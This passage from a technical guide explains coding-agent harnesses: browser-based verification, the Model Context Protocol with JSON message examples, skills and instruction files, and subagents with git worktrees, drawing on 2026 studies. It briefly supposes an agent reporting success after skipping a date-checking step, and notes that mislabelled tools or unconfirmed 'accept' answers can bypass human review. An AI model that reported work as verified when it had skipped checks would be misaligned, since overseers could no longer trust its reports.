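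In one case, GPT-6-Astra repaired a resizing fault in a drawing application, then dragged the resized object to see what would happen. This revealed a second fault: the application lost track of the selected object. The model repaired that too. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed the resizing but submitted their work with the second fault still in it.

In *FullStack-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a browser tool by removing it. Their system builds complete websites, and the tool sends a second agent to use the site while software monitors the browser console and the terminal for errors. With Qwen3-Coder-480B as the model, the system scored 64.7% on 647 front-end tests with the tool and 51.9% without it. The experiment does not separate the benefit of using the site from that of reading the errors.

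Browser feedback may add less when the agent already has detailed test errors. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) used a benchmark of 1,000 web development tasks that gives the agent a second attempt if its first fails the tests. Before the second attempt, another model wrote a script that opened the page, clicked on things and recorded details such as an element's actual text or style. The coding model MiniMax M2.7 then solved 38 of 66 retried tasks (57.6%), compared with 45.1% in a run with test errors alone. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

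With WatchPoint added, the share of all tasks that the stronger coding model, GLM-5, solved within two attempts fell from 44.5% to 37.7%. That drop is also within the normal variation between runs, but the logs contain examples of how the feedback could do harm. Some scripts opened the wrong address, and some correct observations pointed to the wrong cause, so the model changed code that worked. WatchPoint now passes on raw observations, but in an earlier version a model interpreted them first. That model invented a page title and several server errors, and the number of tasks solved at the first attempt in one project fell from 11 to 4 out of 20.

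Screenshots seem to help more with finding a bug than with fixing it. In *Coding with Eyes* (2026), a study of programs with graphical interfaces, giving the repairing model a screenshot of the bug raised the share of tasks solved from 27.64% to only 28.29%, though it did improve the programs' appearance.

### When the page looks right and the data are wrong

Suppose the booking site had saved the guest's arrival as 15 March by mistake. The original display bug would have shown that date as 14 March, so the confirmation page would have looked correct, and checking only the screen would have missed both faults.

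Lu and colleagues describe a generated website that accepts a form and shows a success notice but stores nothing. They measured how much such faults can inflate a score. WebGen-Agent, an earlier system for building websites, passed 67.2% of their server tests when a judge looked only at the server's responses, but 39.6% when the database logs also had to show the right activity. Their own system's score fell from 83.4% to 77.8%.

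*FlowCheck* (2026) documents similar faults in applications that people built by describing them to an AI system. In one shop, the displayed total ignored the discount code and the contents of the cart. Stronger models can still make this kind of error. *EvoWeb* (2026) sorted the failed tests of four Claude models by cause. Crashes and build errors made up only 2.2% of Claude Fable 5's failures, compared with 13.7–17.3% for the other three, but a larger share of its failures came from incorrect values and styling. An agent that opens the page is more likely to notice a crash than a wrong value, which may look plausible.

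Reloading the page catches some of these faults. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a test agent that edits a title, saves it and reloads the page. The old title comes back, so the test agent reports to the coding agent that the change was not saved.

A reload can also bring back a wrong value that the site did save. *LiveUIBench* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore reads some saved records directly instead of through the page. This can reveal, for example, that the application created a second record when the user asked it to change the first. In the main test of 500 tasks, the applications that Grok 4.5 generated passed every opening check in 496, but only 15.2% of the tasks succeeded from start to finish. In these applications, a model also carries out the user's requests, so the figures do not transfer directly to ordinary websites. When the screen and the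 data disagreed, the application had more often recorded an operation without showing the right result than the reverse.

On the booking site, the agent could make a reservation for 14 March through the form, reload the confirmation page, and then query the database. The database should contain exactly one new booking, with the arrival date 2026-03-14.

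## Connecting outside tools through the Model Context Protocol

Suppose guests of the booking site send their complaints to an online help desk. To find out who else saw a wrong date, the agent could open the help desk's website in a browser, run its command-line program if it has one, or use tools that the help desk supplies for agents. Without a common format, every pair of harness and service would need its own connection, so five harnesses and 20 services would need 100. If each harness and each service implements one shared protocol, 25 implementations are enough.

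Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems, as Granados recounts in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

### Host, client and server

The official architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) defines three roles. The host is the AI application, which for a coding agent is the harness. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host. A client is the part of the host that handles the connection to one server, so a harness connected to three servers contains three clients. The model receives tool definitions and results as text, as it does with the harness's own tools, and takes no part in the protocol.

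A local server is a process on the user's machine. The host usually starts it and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text streams that command-line programs use. Unless something restricts the process, it has the user's permissions, so it can read the user's files and send them over the network, even if its only tool formats dates.

A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP. The server cannot open the user's files. It receives only what the client sends, which can include file contents that the model copies into a tool call. To act in the user's account, the server typically needs a token, a credential that the client sends with each request. The token's permissions limit what the server can read or change there.

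### From the list of tools to the result

The programmer connects the help desk's remote server and asks the agent to find guests' reports of wrong dates. The client first requests the list of tools:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/list",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
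    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` field gives the protocol version and the client's abilities. Here, "elicitation" means that the client can put a server's questions to the user. Every request must include this field, but the later examples leave it out for brevity. The server returns two tools:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
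        "name": "search_reports",
        "description": "Finds guests' problem reports by keyword.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["query"]
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "close_report",
        "description": "Closes a report and emails the guest who sent it.",
        "inputSchema": {
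          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "report_id": { "type": "string" } },
          "required": ["report_id"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

The last two fields let the client reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and share it between users. The harness adds both definitions to the tools it already sends to the model. The description of `search_reports` fits the programmer's request, so the model writes an ordinary tool call with that name, and the client turns it into an MCP request:

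```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_reports",
    "arguments": { "query": "wrong date" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the search and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "R-118: Booked 14 March, confirmation shows 13 March."
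      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The harness copies the text into the conversation, and the model continues from there. The model normally sees only a tool's definition, not the server's code. If the description of `close_report` left out the email that the tool sends to a guest, the model would have no warning of it.

### What changed on 28 July 2026

In the previous version of the protocol, a client had to send an `initialize` request before it could call a tool. A remote server replied with a session identifier, which tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This was awkward for large services that spread their traffic over many copies. The revision of 28 July 2026 removed both the `initialize` request and the session. Every request now contains what the server needs to process it, so any copy can respond.

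Some tools have to remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server can return an identifier for the basket, which the model includes in later calls. The Model Context Protocol project reports in its release announcement (2026) that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. The identifier does have to stay in the conversation.

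The revision also changed how a server gets information from the user in the middle of a call. Previously the server sent its own request to the client, which required an open connection. Now it ends the call with a question. If the agent calls `close_report` for R-118, the help desk's server can return this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
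    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_email": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Close R-118 and email the guest?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "a7f3c9"
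  }
}
```

The harness shows the question to the programmer. The client then repeats the original call under a new number and attaches the answer:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "close_report",
    "arguments": { "report_id": "R-118" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_email": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirm": true }
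      }
    },
    "requestState": "a7f3c9"
  }
}
```

The server can store its progress in `requestState`, which the client returns unchanged, so a different copy of the server can finish the job. Because a malicious client could alter this string, the specification requires servers to treat it as untrusted.

Supabase, a database company, plans to use such questions to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data. But a server may send these questions only to clients that have declared support for them. The specification's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* page also lets the client collect the answer from "the user or other sources", so an "accept" answer does not prove that a person saw the question.

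The revision deprecated "sampling", which let a server use the host's language model, and required a wait of at least twelve months before removing it. It also recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order. If the order changed between sessions, so would the text at the start of each model call, and the provider could not reuse its earlier computation.

### The cost of many tools

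A harness that sends every tool definition to the model sends them again at each step. If a server's definitions take up 10,000 tokens, a 20-step job includes 200,000 tokens of definitions, even if the agent uses none of the tools. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) lists three sources of cost differences between harnesses: this repeated text, the conversation history, and the number of steps. Providers charge less for text they have processed before, but the definitions still take up room in the context window.

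*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports what several harnesses sent when connected to GitHub's official MCP server, which offers 44 tools. Claude Code sent 74 tool definitions with every request: 44 from the server, 27 of its own, and three for reading other data from MCP servers.

More tools also give the model more ways to choose wrongly. Suppose the programmer connects a bug tracker alongside the help desk, and both servers offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that the client make such names distinct, for instance by putting an identifier for the server in front of each. The name a server reports for itself is not a reliable identifier, because another server may use the same one. Even with distinct names, the model could struggle to choose between tools described as "finds reports by keyword"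 and "finds issues by keyword", since both would seem to fit a request about wrong dates. If it searched only the bug tracker and found nothing, it could conclude that no guest had complained.

*MCP vs. CLI* (Hou, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measured tool-use errors on 50 long tasks in two simulated businesses, with 113 and 140 tools. Most tasks required 50 to 100 tool calls. When GPT-5.4 worked over MCP, its rate of tool-selection errors was 20% without reasoning and 7% with it. Errors in the content of a call, such as a badly built query, were more common, at 36% without reasoning and 16% with it. The experiment did not vary the number of tools for the same task, so it cannot show how quickly errors grow as a user connects more servers.

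### Tool search

With tool search, the harness gives the model one tool for finding others and keeps most definitions out of the conversation until the model needs them. The booking agent might search for "guest complaints", receive the definition of `search_reports`, and then call it. Hermes, an open-source harness, sent only seven definitions per request in the GitHub test. Two of them gave access to the whole server, one by listing and describing the available tools and the other by running any of them by name.

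Hermes, which has tool search, used a median of 70,836 input tokens for a completed job over MCP, compared with 216,986 for four harnesses that sent all 44 tool definitions. Tool search may not be the reason for this 3.1-fold difference. Alier Forment and colleagues had only four completed runs with Hermes, and they warn that it differs from the other harnesses in many ways. When no MCP server was attached, Hermes also used fewer tokens than three of the four harnesses and about as many as the fourth. Three of the four used fewer tokens with the 44 definitions than without them.

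Searching for tools also has drawbacks. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes how Prime Video's engineers load tools on demand. Each search adds a delay, so they suggest loading the tools every session needs at the start. Agents also still struggle to pick the right tool when definitions overlap. If a search misses the right tool, that tool's definition may never reach the model.

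Nordic APIs' *MCP vs. CLI* describes a test in which Smithery, which runs a directory of MCP servers, gave agents access to 826 GitHub tools. With every tool definition loaded over MCP, the agents succeeded in 100% of cases and used a median of 76,101 tokens. With command-line versions of the tools and a search function, they succeeded in 87.5%, used 79,375 tokens and took about five seconds longer. This suggests that search can reduce accuracy without saving tokens or time, but the test also changed the interface, so it does not isolate the effect of search.

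### MCP or the command line

GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, can perform many of the same operations as its MCP server. Models' training data includes a great deal of text about such programs, and an agent needs only one tool definition, for the shell, to run them all. Some developers therefore argue that MCP is wasteful. Published estimates of its token use range from about 3 to 35 times that of command-line programs.

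Alier Forment and colleagues tested seven harnesses with five models on a GitHub task. The agent had to find an issue in a repository, create a branch, apply a given patch, commit it, open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository after each run instead of trusting the agent's report. Five harnesses completed the task both with the MCP server and with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. The other two, pi and Tau, don't support MCP.

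| Harness | Median input tokens, command line | Median input tokens, MCP |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 14,660 | – |
| Tau | 16,459 | – |
| Codex | 82,378 | 1,325,312 |
| Hermes | 83,954 | 70,836 |
| opencode | 137,800 | 130,382 |
| qwen-code | 297,649 | 219,075 |
| Claude Code | 410,797 | 235,892 |

The table covers only completed runs. Each figure comes from two to four runs, and the mix of models differs between figures. A fairer test of the interface compares the same model in the same harness. In the 13 such pairs, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command line, with a median of 0.93. The ratio of 29 came from a small Qwen model in Codex that made 108 tool calls before it finished. Nine of the ratios lay between 0.61 and 1.30, and repeating an unchanged run can easily produce differences of that size. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

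The gap between harnesses is much harder to attribute to chance. With that same Qwen model and only the command line, Tau used 17,416 input tokens to complete the job and qwen-code used 306,490, nearly 18 times as many. The paper's title is well supported for token use on this job, but not for success rates, because three of 19 runs failed with each interface in the five harnesses that support both. The study also doesn't establish why pi and Tau use so few tokens, since they differ from the others in more than their lack of MCP.

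A setup mistake in one run initially skewed the study's comparison. The researchers had entered the name of the MCP server's credential instead of its value, so GitHub refused every call. The run looked like a normal partial failure, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the cause. Counting that run as a failure put the share of MCP spending wasted on failed runs above 40%. After they fixed the mistake and repeated the run, the share was 12.9%, compared with 2.2% for the command line. Even the corrected figures are uncertain because so few runs failed on either side.

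The GitHub job is also favourable to the command line, because `gh` is mature and well known. Hou and colleagues removed this advantage by generating a command-line program from the MCP definitions, so that both interfaces offered exactly the same operations. A short instruction file, or skill, told the agent where to find the program and its help text. On the business with more data, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 17.7% of the tasks with commands and 8.5% with MCP. On the lighter one, MCP led by 11.8% to 7.3%. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did about equally well with either interface, though their costs differed:

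| | Calls to the model per run | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, MCP | 16.0 | $2.84 | $18.90 |
| Opus 4.8, command line | 42.2 | $3.52 | $25.10 |
| GPT-5.5, MCP | 22.0 | $3.51 | $25.20 |
| GPT-5.5, command line | 45.2 | $2.11 | $12.80 |

Hou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the harnesses. Claude Code, which ran Opus, saves large MCP results to files, while OpenAI's Agents SDK, which ran GPT-5.5, resends them to the model at each step. Dividing the cost per run by the cost per solved task gives success rates of about 14% to 16%, so the tasks were hard with either interface.

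When agents had both interfaces, they did not reliably pick the better one. In Hou and colleagues' tests, they almost always used MCP. In an earlier experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, agents had a GitHub MCP server in all 21 runs, but used only its tools in six and only the shell in another six. Familiarity may explain the difference, since models know `gh` from training but had never seen the generated program. Telling agents which interface to use had little effect, but removing the credentials for the alternative worked better.

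MCP is often unnecessary for a service with a good command-line program. In the main test, pi and Tau completed all eight of their runs without it. MCP matters more when a service has no such program, or when an operator wants the agent to have a fixed list of operations instead of a shell.

### What the specification asks of applications

The specification's page on tools, which the Model Context Protocol project maintains, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls. It then lists three things that applications SHOULD do:

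- make clear which tools they expose to the model;
- show a clear visual sign when a tool runs;
- ask the user to confirm operations.

According to the page's security advice, clients SHOULD ask users to confirm sensitive operations, show them a call's inputs before sending those inputs to the server, and log tool use.

In technical standards, a capitalized MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The same page states that the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so each application's developer decides whether users see a call and whether they can stop it. A harness that runs every MCP call without showing it to the user goes against the recommendation, but it can still exchange valid messages with any server, because the `tools/call` request is the same whether or not the user sees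 it.

The Model Context Protocol project uses stronger wording on the specification's front page, where it writes that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". But this "must" is in lower case, and in the specification such words have their formal meaning only in all capitals.

A server can attach annotations to a tool, for example to mark it as read-only. Clients MUST treat these annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server, so an application cannot safely skip user confirmation just because an untrusted server marks a tool as read-only. The server's developer could mislabel a tool that deletes records, and the harness would then run it without asking the user.

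## Skills and instruction files

The help desk's MCP server lets the agent search guests' reports, but it contains nothing about how the booking site's team checks a repaired date. The team could type that procedure into every request or save it in a file. The file can be a skill, which the agent opens when the task seems to call for it, or an instruction file, which the harness gives to the model in every session.

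### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in 2025. Barbaste and colleagues found support for it in nine of the eleven harnesses they studied, and support for MCP in eight. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, `SKILL.md`, which must begin with a name and a description. A skill for the booking site could look like this:

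```markdown
---
name: check-booking-dates
description: Checks that the booking site shows and saves the right dates. Use after any change to code that handles dates.
---

1. Start the site with `npm start`.
2. Run `node scripts/check-dates.js --arrival 2026-03-14`.
   It makes a booking, reloads the page and reads the database.
3. If it prints a mismatch, read `references/time-zones.md`.
```

A skill's name can have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. Its description can have up to 1,024 characters. The skill's author can write anything below these two fields. Most public skills are short. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 767,430 public skills and found that 60% consisted of a single file and that the median `SKILL.md` had about 1,200 tokens.

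### Loading in stages

The model receives a skill in stages, an approach Anthropic calls "progressive disclosure". When a session starts, the harness adds the name and description of every installed skill to the model's input, using roughly 100 tokens per skill. If the model judges that a skill applies, it reads the full `SKILL.md`, which Agent Skills recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. The model opens other files in the folder only when it needs them.

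In the booking job, the model starts with only the skill's name and description. After editing the date code, it reads `SKILL.md` with a file-reading tool, a shell command or, in some harnesses, a special loading tool. The instructions then enter the conversation like any other tool result. When the model runs the script, only the output enters the conversation. If all the dates match, the model never opens the file on time zones.

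### How skills differ from tools and instruction files

| | What it is | What the model receives at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function that the harness runs when the model calls it | Name, description and arguments |
| MCP server | A program that offers tools | Its tools' definitions, or a way to search them |
| Skill | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts | Name and description |
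| Instruction file | Standing instructions for a project | The whole text |

A skill explains how to do something, while a tool lets the agent act. For example, a booking skill can include a script that makes a reservation and reads the database, but the agent needs a shell or another tool that runs code to execute it. An agent with a shell could write the same program itself, but the skill saves it that work and supplies a procedure that the team has already tested.

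The harness has no schema for the script's arguments, so `SKILL.md` has to explain them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends stating exactly how to run a script, including its parameters, input formats and expected output, because naming it is not enough.

A skill's author can use the optional `allowed-tools` field to list tools that the agent may run without asking the user. The field is experimental, and only some harnesses support it.

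An instruction file suits short rules that apply to every task, such as "run `npm test` before finishing" or "do not edit files in `dist`". Codex reads `AGENTS.md`, and Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories with such files. A procedure for checking dates on a website fits better in a skill, since most work on the site does not involve dates.

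### Whether skills raise success

Two large controlled studies reached different results. Li and colleagues used 87 tasks from eight fields, each with a set of expert-curated skills. Eighteen combinations of harness and model attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 points. On the 16 software engineering tasks, the pass rate rose from 37.6% to 49.2%.

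The study's choice of tasks favoured skills. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they chose skills from the top quarter on their own quality scale. The study therefore measures how much good skills can help on suitable tasks, and the average public skill probably helps less.

Skills raised the cost of an attempt from $5.21 to $6.74 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, but lowered it slightly for Codex with GPT-5.5, from $3.08 to $2.99. The five tasks with the longest skill documentation gained only 0.7 points, while tasks with short or standard-length skills gained 19.0 to 21.5 points.

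In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no average benefit from skills. They took 98 public skills for software work, generated ten tasks from the text of each, and ran every task with and without the skill in four combinations of harness and model. They loaded each skill with an explicit command, so the agent could not overlook it. Across 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed was 76.6% without skills and 76.9% with them. Four skills had a significant positive effect, two a significant negative effect, and 92 no significant effect.

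With 98 skills and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone could produce about five significant results, so six is not many. The two largest effects are more convincing because they appeared in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised the score by 17.7 points. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper, but only 20 of the 40 runs without the skill did. The tasks came from the skill's text, so the checks may be biased towards its approach. A skill for asynchronous programming in Python lowered the score by 17.0 points.

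The two studies are compatible if a skill helps mainly by supplying a step that the agent would otherwise leave out. In one set of ten tasks, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the project's test tools only four times without a skill. With a testing skill, it installed them every time, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations nearly always installed the tools anyway and gained no consistent benefit. Li and colleagues' tasks required more specialized procedures, so agents had more steps they could miss.

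Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, compared runs with and without skills and classified how the skills affected the agent's work. In 65.7% of cases, the skill made the agent's procedure more consistent, for example in the setup, the order of steps or the final checks. The skill mainly supplied missing facts in only 4.5% of cases. The researchers built the skills from earlier attempts at benchmark tasks, and the effect depended on whether those attempts had succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex solved 59.4% of tasks without skills, 75.5% with skills based on five successful attempts, and 51.6% with skills based on five failures.

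### Evidence on instruction files

Gloaguen and colleagues tested instruction files with Claude Code, Qwen Code and two models in Codex. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. The agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with an agent-generated file. The agents also attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks with and without a generated file.

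| Compared with no file | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file, 300 SWE-bench tasks | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Generated file, 138 new tasks | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Developers' file, 138 new tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect, so none of these results is strong evidence that the files help or harm. Files written by developers did significantly better than generated ones (p = 0.038). Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks.

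The agents did follow the instructions. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. But repository overviews did not help them reach the relevant files in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the project's existing documentation lacks. They tested whether the code worked, so their results would not reflect other benefits, such as code that follows the team's conventions.

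Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no effect on success in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri calculated that a study this small would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

Instruction files may still save time. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This comparison covers only five tasks, and there was no such effect with Codex. Khatri also cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, in which instruction files shortened running times and reduced the number of tokens agents wrote.

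### When the agent never opens the relevant skill

Agents often leave skills unopened even when only the right ones are installed. In Li and colleagues' tests, Codex with GPT-5.5 opened at least one of the task's skills in 99% of attempts, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 in 68%, and the lowest-scoring combination in 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the open-source harness OpenHands, opened one in 54% of attempts and solved 68.7% of those. The published counts imply that it solved about 34% of the rest, almost the same as its pass rate without skills. Some of this gap may come from differences between the tasks where it opened a skill and those where it didn't.

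Agents load a smaller share of the relevant skills as more irrelevant ones are installed. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested three open models on 82 tasks from SkillsBench, adding up to 1,000 irrelevant skills. The share of relevant skills that the agents loaded fell from 73.6% with none added to 53.3% with 100 and 27.4% with 1,000. Over the same range, the share of runs in which they loaded no skill at all rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

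Task success fell less sharply, so the failure is easy to miss. The chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. In a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.6, it fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, even though the share of relevant skills loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%.

The models picked 73.9% of the relevant skills when Liu and colleagues asked them to choose from the full list without doing the task. On ten tasks, replacing the irrelevant entries with placeholders of similar length raised the share of relevant skills loaded from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list was not the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues conclude that the irrelevant skills' descriptions distract the model, and that choosing skills competes with doing the task.

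A separate model call can choose up to five skills before the work begins. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, this step brought the success rate back to 51.6% and cut the input from 1.95 million tokens per run to about 530,000. However, it may leave out a skill that the agent needs later.

Jiang and colleagues found that agents often opened the wrong skills. As the number of available skills grew from 5 to 100, the share of opened skills that matched the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. In contrast, most of the skills that Liu and colleagues' agents loaded were relevant. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues designated only one skill for each task and sometimes added similar ones. Success remained stable in Jiang and colleagues' test, partly because related skills could also help.

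The harness can also rule out a skill before the model chooses. Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026) warns that a harness may shorten or drop descriptions when the user has installed many extensions. The model may also skip a matching skill if the task looks simple.

On the booking site, the agent could fix the server's date code, see all 42 tests pass and report success without opening the date-checking skill. The browser script would still show guests the wrong date, and the programmer couldn't tell from the test results that the agent had skipped a check.

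### When the agent follows outdated or copied instructions

A team might move its date code to a new folder but leave the old location in `AGENTS.md`. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested three cases of outdated instructions, and agents acted on them in two. In the third, agents found the right file directly from the bug report or the tests. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs but mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two of them, so a user reading their messages would rarely learn where the wrong path came from. Three cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in ordinary projects.

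An outdated path may produce an error, but *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that an outdated skill can also fail silently. For example, the booking skill might recommend a test command that still runs but covers only the old date file, so it would report success whatever the new code did.

Agents may also run a skill's script without checking its assumptions. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, an agent wrote a skill whose script assumed a 3D scan was in millimetres. Two later runs used the script unchanged and calculated a mass that differed from the expected answer by a factor of about 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre interpretation too, so the assumption may not have been wrong, but neither run checked it.

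A skill copied from another project can be correct there and wrong for the current task. Han and colleagues asked Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 to create four workflow files in a folder called `ci`. Without a skill, it passed all 16 checks. With a public skill for GitHub workflows, it followed the skill's template, put the files under `.github/workflows`, and failed 14 checks. Across the study, adding a skill lowered the score by at least 50 points in 118 pairs of runs. In 39 of these pairs, required files were missing or in the wrong place only in the run with the skill.

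## Dividing a task: plans, task lists and subagents

The agent needed no plan to repair one date, which took five steps. Suppose the booking site now accepts hotels in other countries, and the programmer asks the agent to give every hotel a time zone and show guests check-in times in that zone. The job requires changes to the database, the confirmation page, the reminder emails and the hotels' settings. An agent can divide the job by choosing one step at a time, by writing a plan and revising it, or by handing parts to subagents, and it can combine these methods.

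### The same job divided in three ways

An agent that chooses one step at a time might search for code that displays times, correct the confirmation page and run the tests. This works if each result reveals the next problem. But if no test covers the reminder emails, nothing prompts the agent to open the email code, and it may stop with the emails still in New York time. Rombaut found that seven of 13 harnesses use this step-by-step loop as their main control structure, though 11 combine several methods.

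With a task list, the agent writes down the parts before it starts:

```text
1. Store a time zone for each hotel
2. Write formatTime(time, zone)               needs 1
3. Use it on the confirmation page            needs 2
4. Use it in the reminder emails              needs 2
5. Let hotels choose their zone in settings   needs 1
6. Test bookings on both sides of a clock change   needs 3, 4
```

All the other parts depend on a choice made in Part 1, which is whether the database stores a time zone's name or its offset. With a name such as `America/New_York`, the software can work out when the clocks change, but with the offset `-05:00`, every summer time will be an hour wrong. Parts 3, 4 and 5 don't depend on each other.

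A harness can store the list outside the conversation so that it doesn't get buried under tool results. In the harness built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes and revises the list with an `update_plan` tool, and the harness adds the current version to the model's input at every step. If the agent finds that text messages also show check-in times, it can add a seventh part to the list. Some harnesses also have a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project without editing it and the user approves the plan before work starts.

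With subagents, the main agent could do parts 1 and 2 itself, hand parts 3, 4 and 5 to three subagents at the same time, and run the final tests when all three have finished. Anthropic advises using the plan to find tasks that touch different files, and doing tasks that share files in sequence.

### How a subagent works

In Claude Code, the main agent starts a subagent with a tool call, roughly like this:

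```json
{
  "name": "Agent",
  "input": {
    "subagent_type": "general-purpose",
    "description": "Time zones in emails",
    "prompt": "Reminder emails show check-in in New York time. Show it in the hotel's zone. Call formatTime(time, zone) from src/dates.js and do not change that file. Zones are names such as America/New_York. Run the email tests and report which files you changed."
  }
}
```

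The harness then runs a second loop with its own context window. According to Anthropic, the subagent receives its own system prompt, details such as the working folder, and the message above. It usually also gets the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state. It does not receive the earlier conversation or the files and skills that the main agent has opened. If the programmer said an hour ago that tests must never email real guests, the subagent will get that instruction only if the main agent repeats it or an instruction file contains it. The subagent also cannot ask the user questions, because Claude Code does not give it the tool for that.

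When the subagent finishes, its final report goes back to the main agent, while its tool calls and their results stay in its own context. Claude Code labels the report as a subagent's output so that instructions inside it do not carry the user's authority. Unlike other subagents, which start fresh, a "fork" inherits the whole conversation. By default, subagents can start other subagents, up to three layers deep, and 20 can run at once.

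Claude Code also offers agent teams, in which several sessions message each other and can share a task list. Anthropic leaves them off by default and warns that they use more tokens than subagents. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes how, for larger jobs, a script can hold the plan and run many subagents.

### Keeping parallel edits apart

If two subagents edit the same folder, one can overwrite the other's work or run tests on the other's half-finished change. Giving each subagent its own git worktree prevents this. A worktree is a separate working folder with its own files and branch (a line of changes), and it shares the repository's history with the main folder. When the subagents finish, someone has to merge their branches. Git automatically combines edits to different places and reports a conflict when both branches changed the same lines.

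OpenAI's *Worktrees* describes two ways to bring changes from a worktree back to the main folder in Codex. "Apply" adds the changes as a patch, while "overwrite" makes the main folder match the worktree. Overwriting from one worktree and then from another would therefore discard the first set of changes.

Git merges text without checking whether the resulting program works. If one subagent defines `formatTime(time, zone)` and another calls `formatTime(zone, time)` in a different file, the merge succeeds but the emails break.

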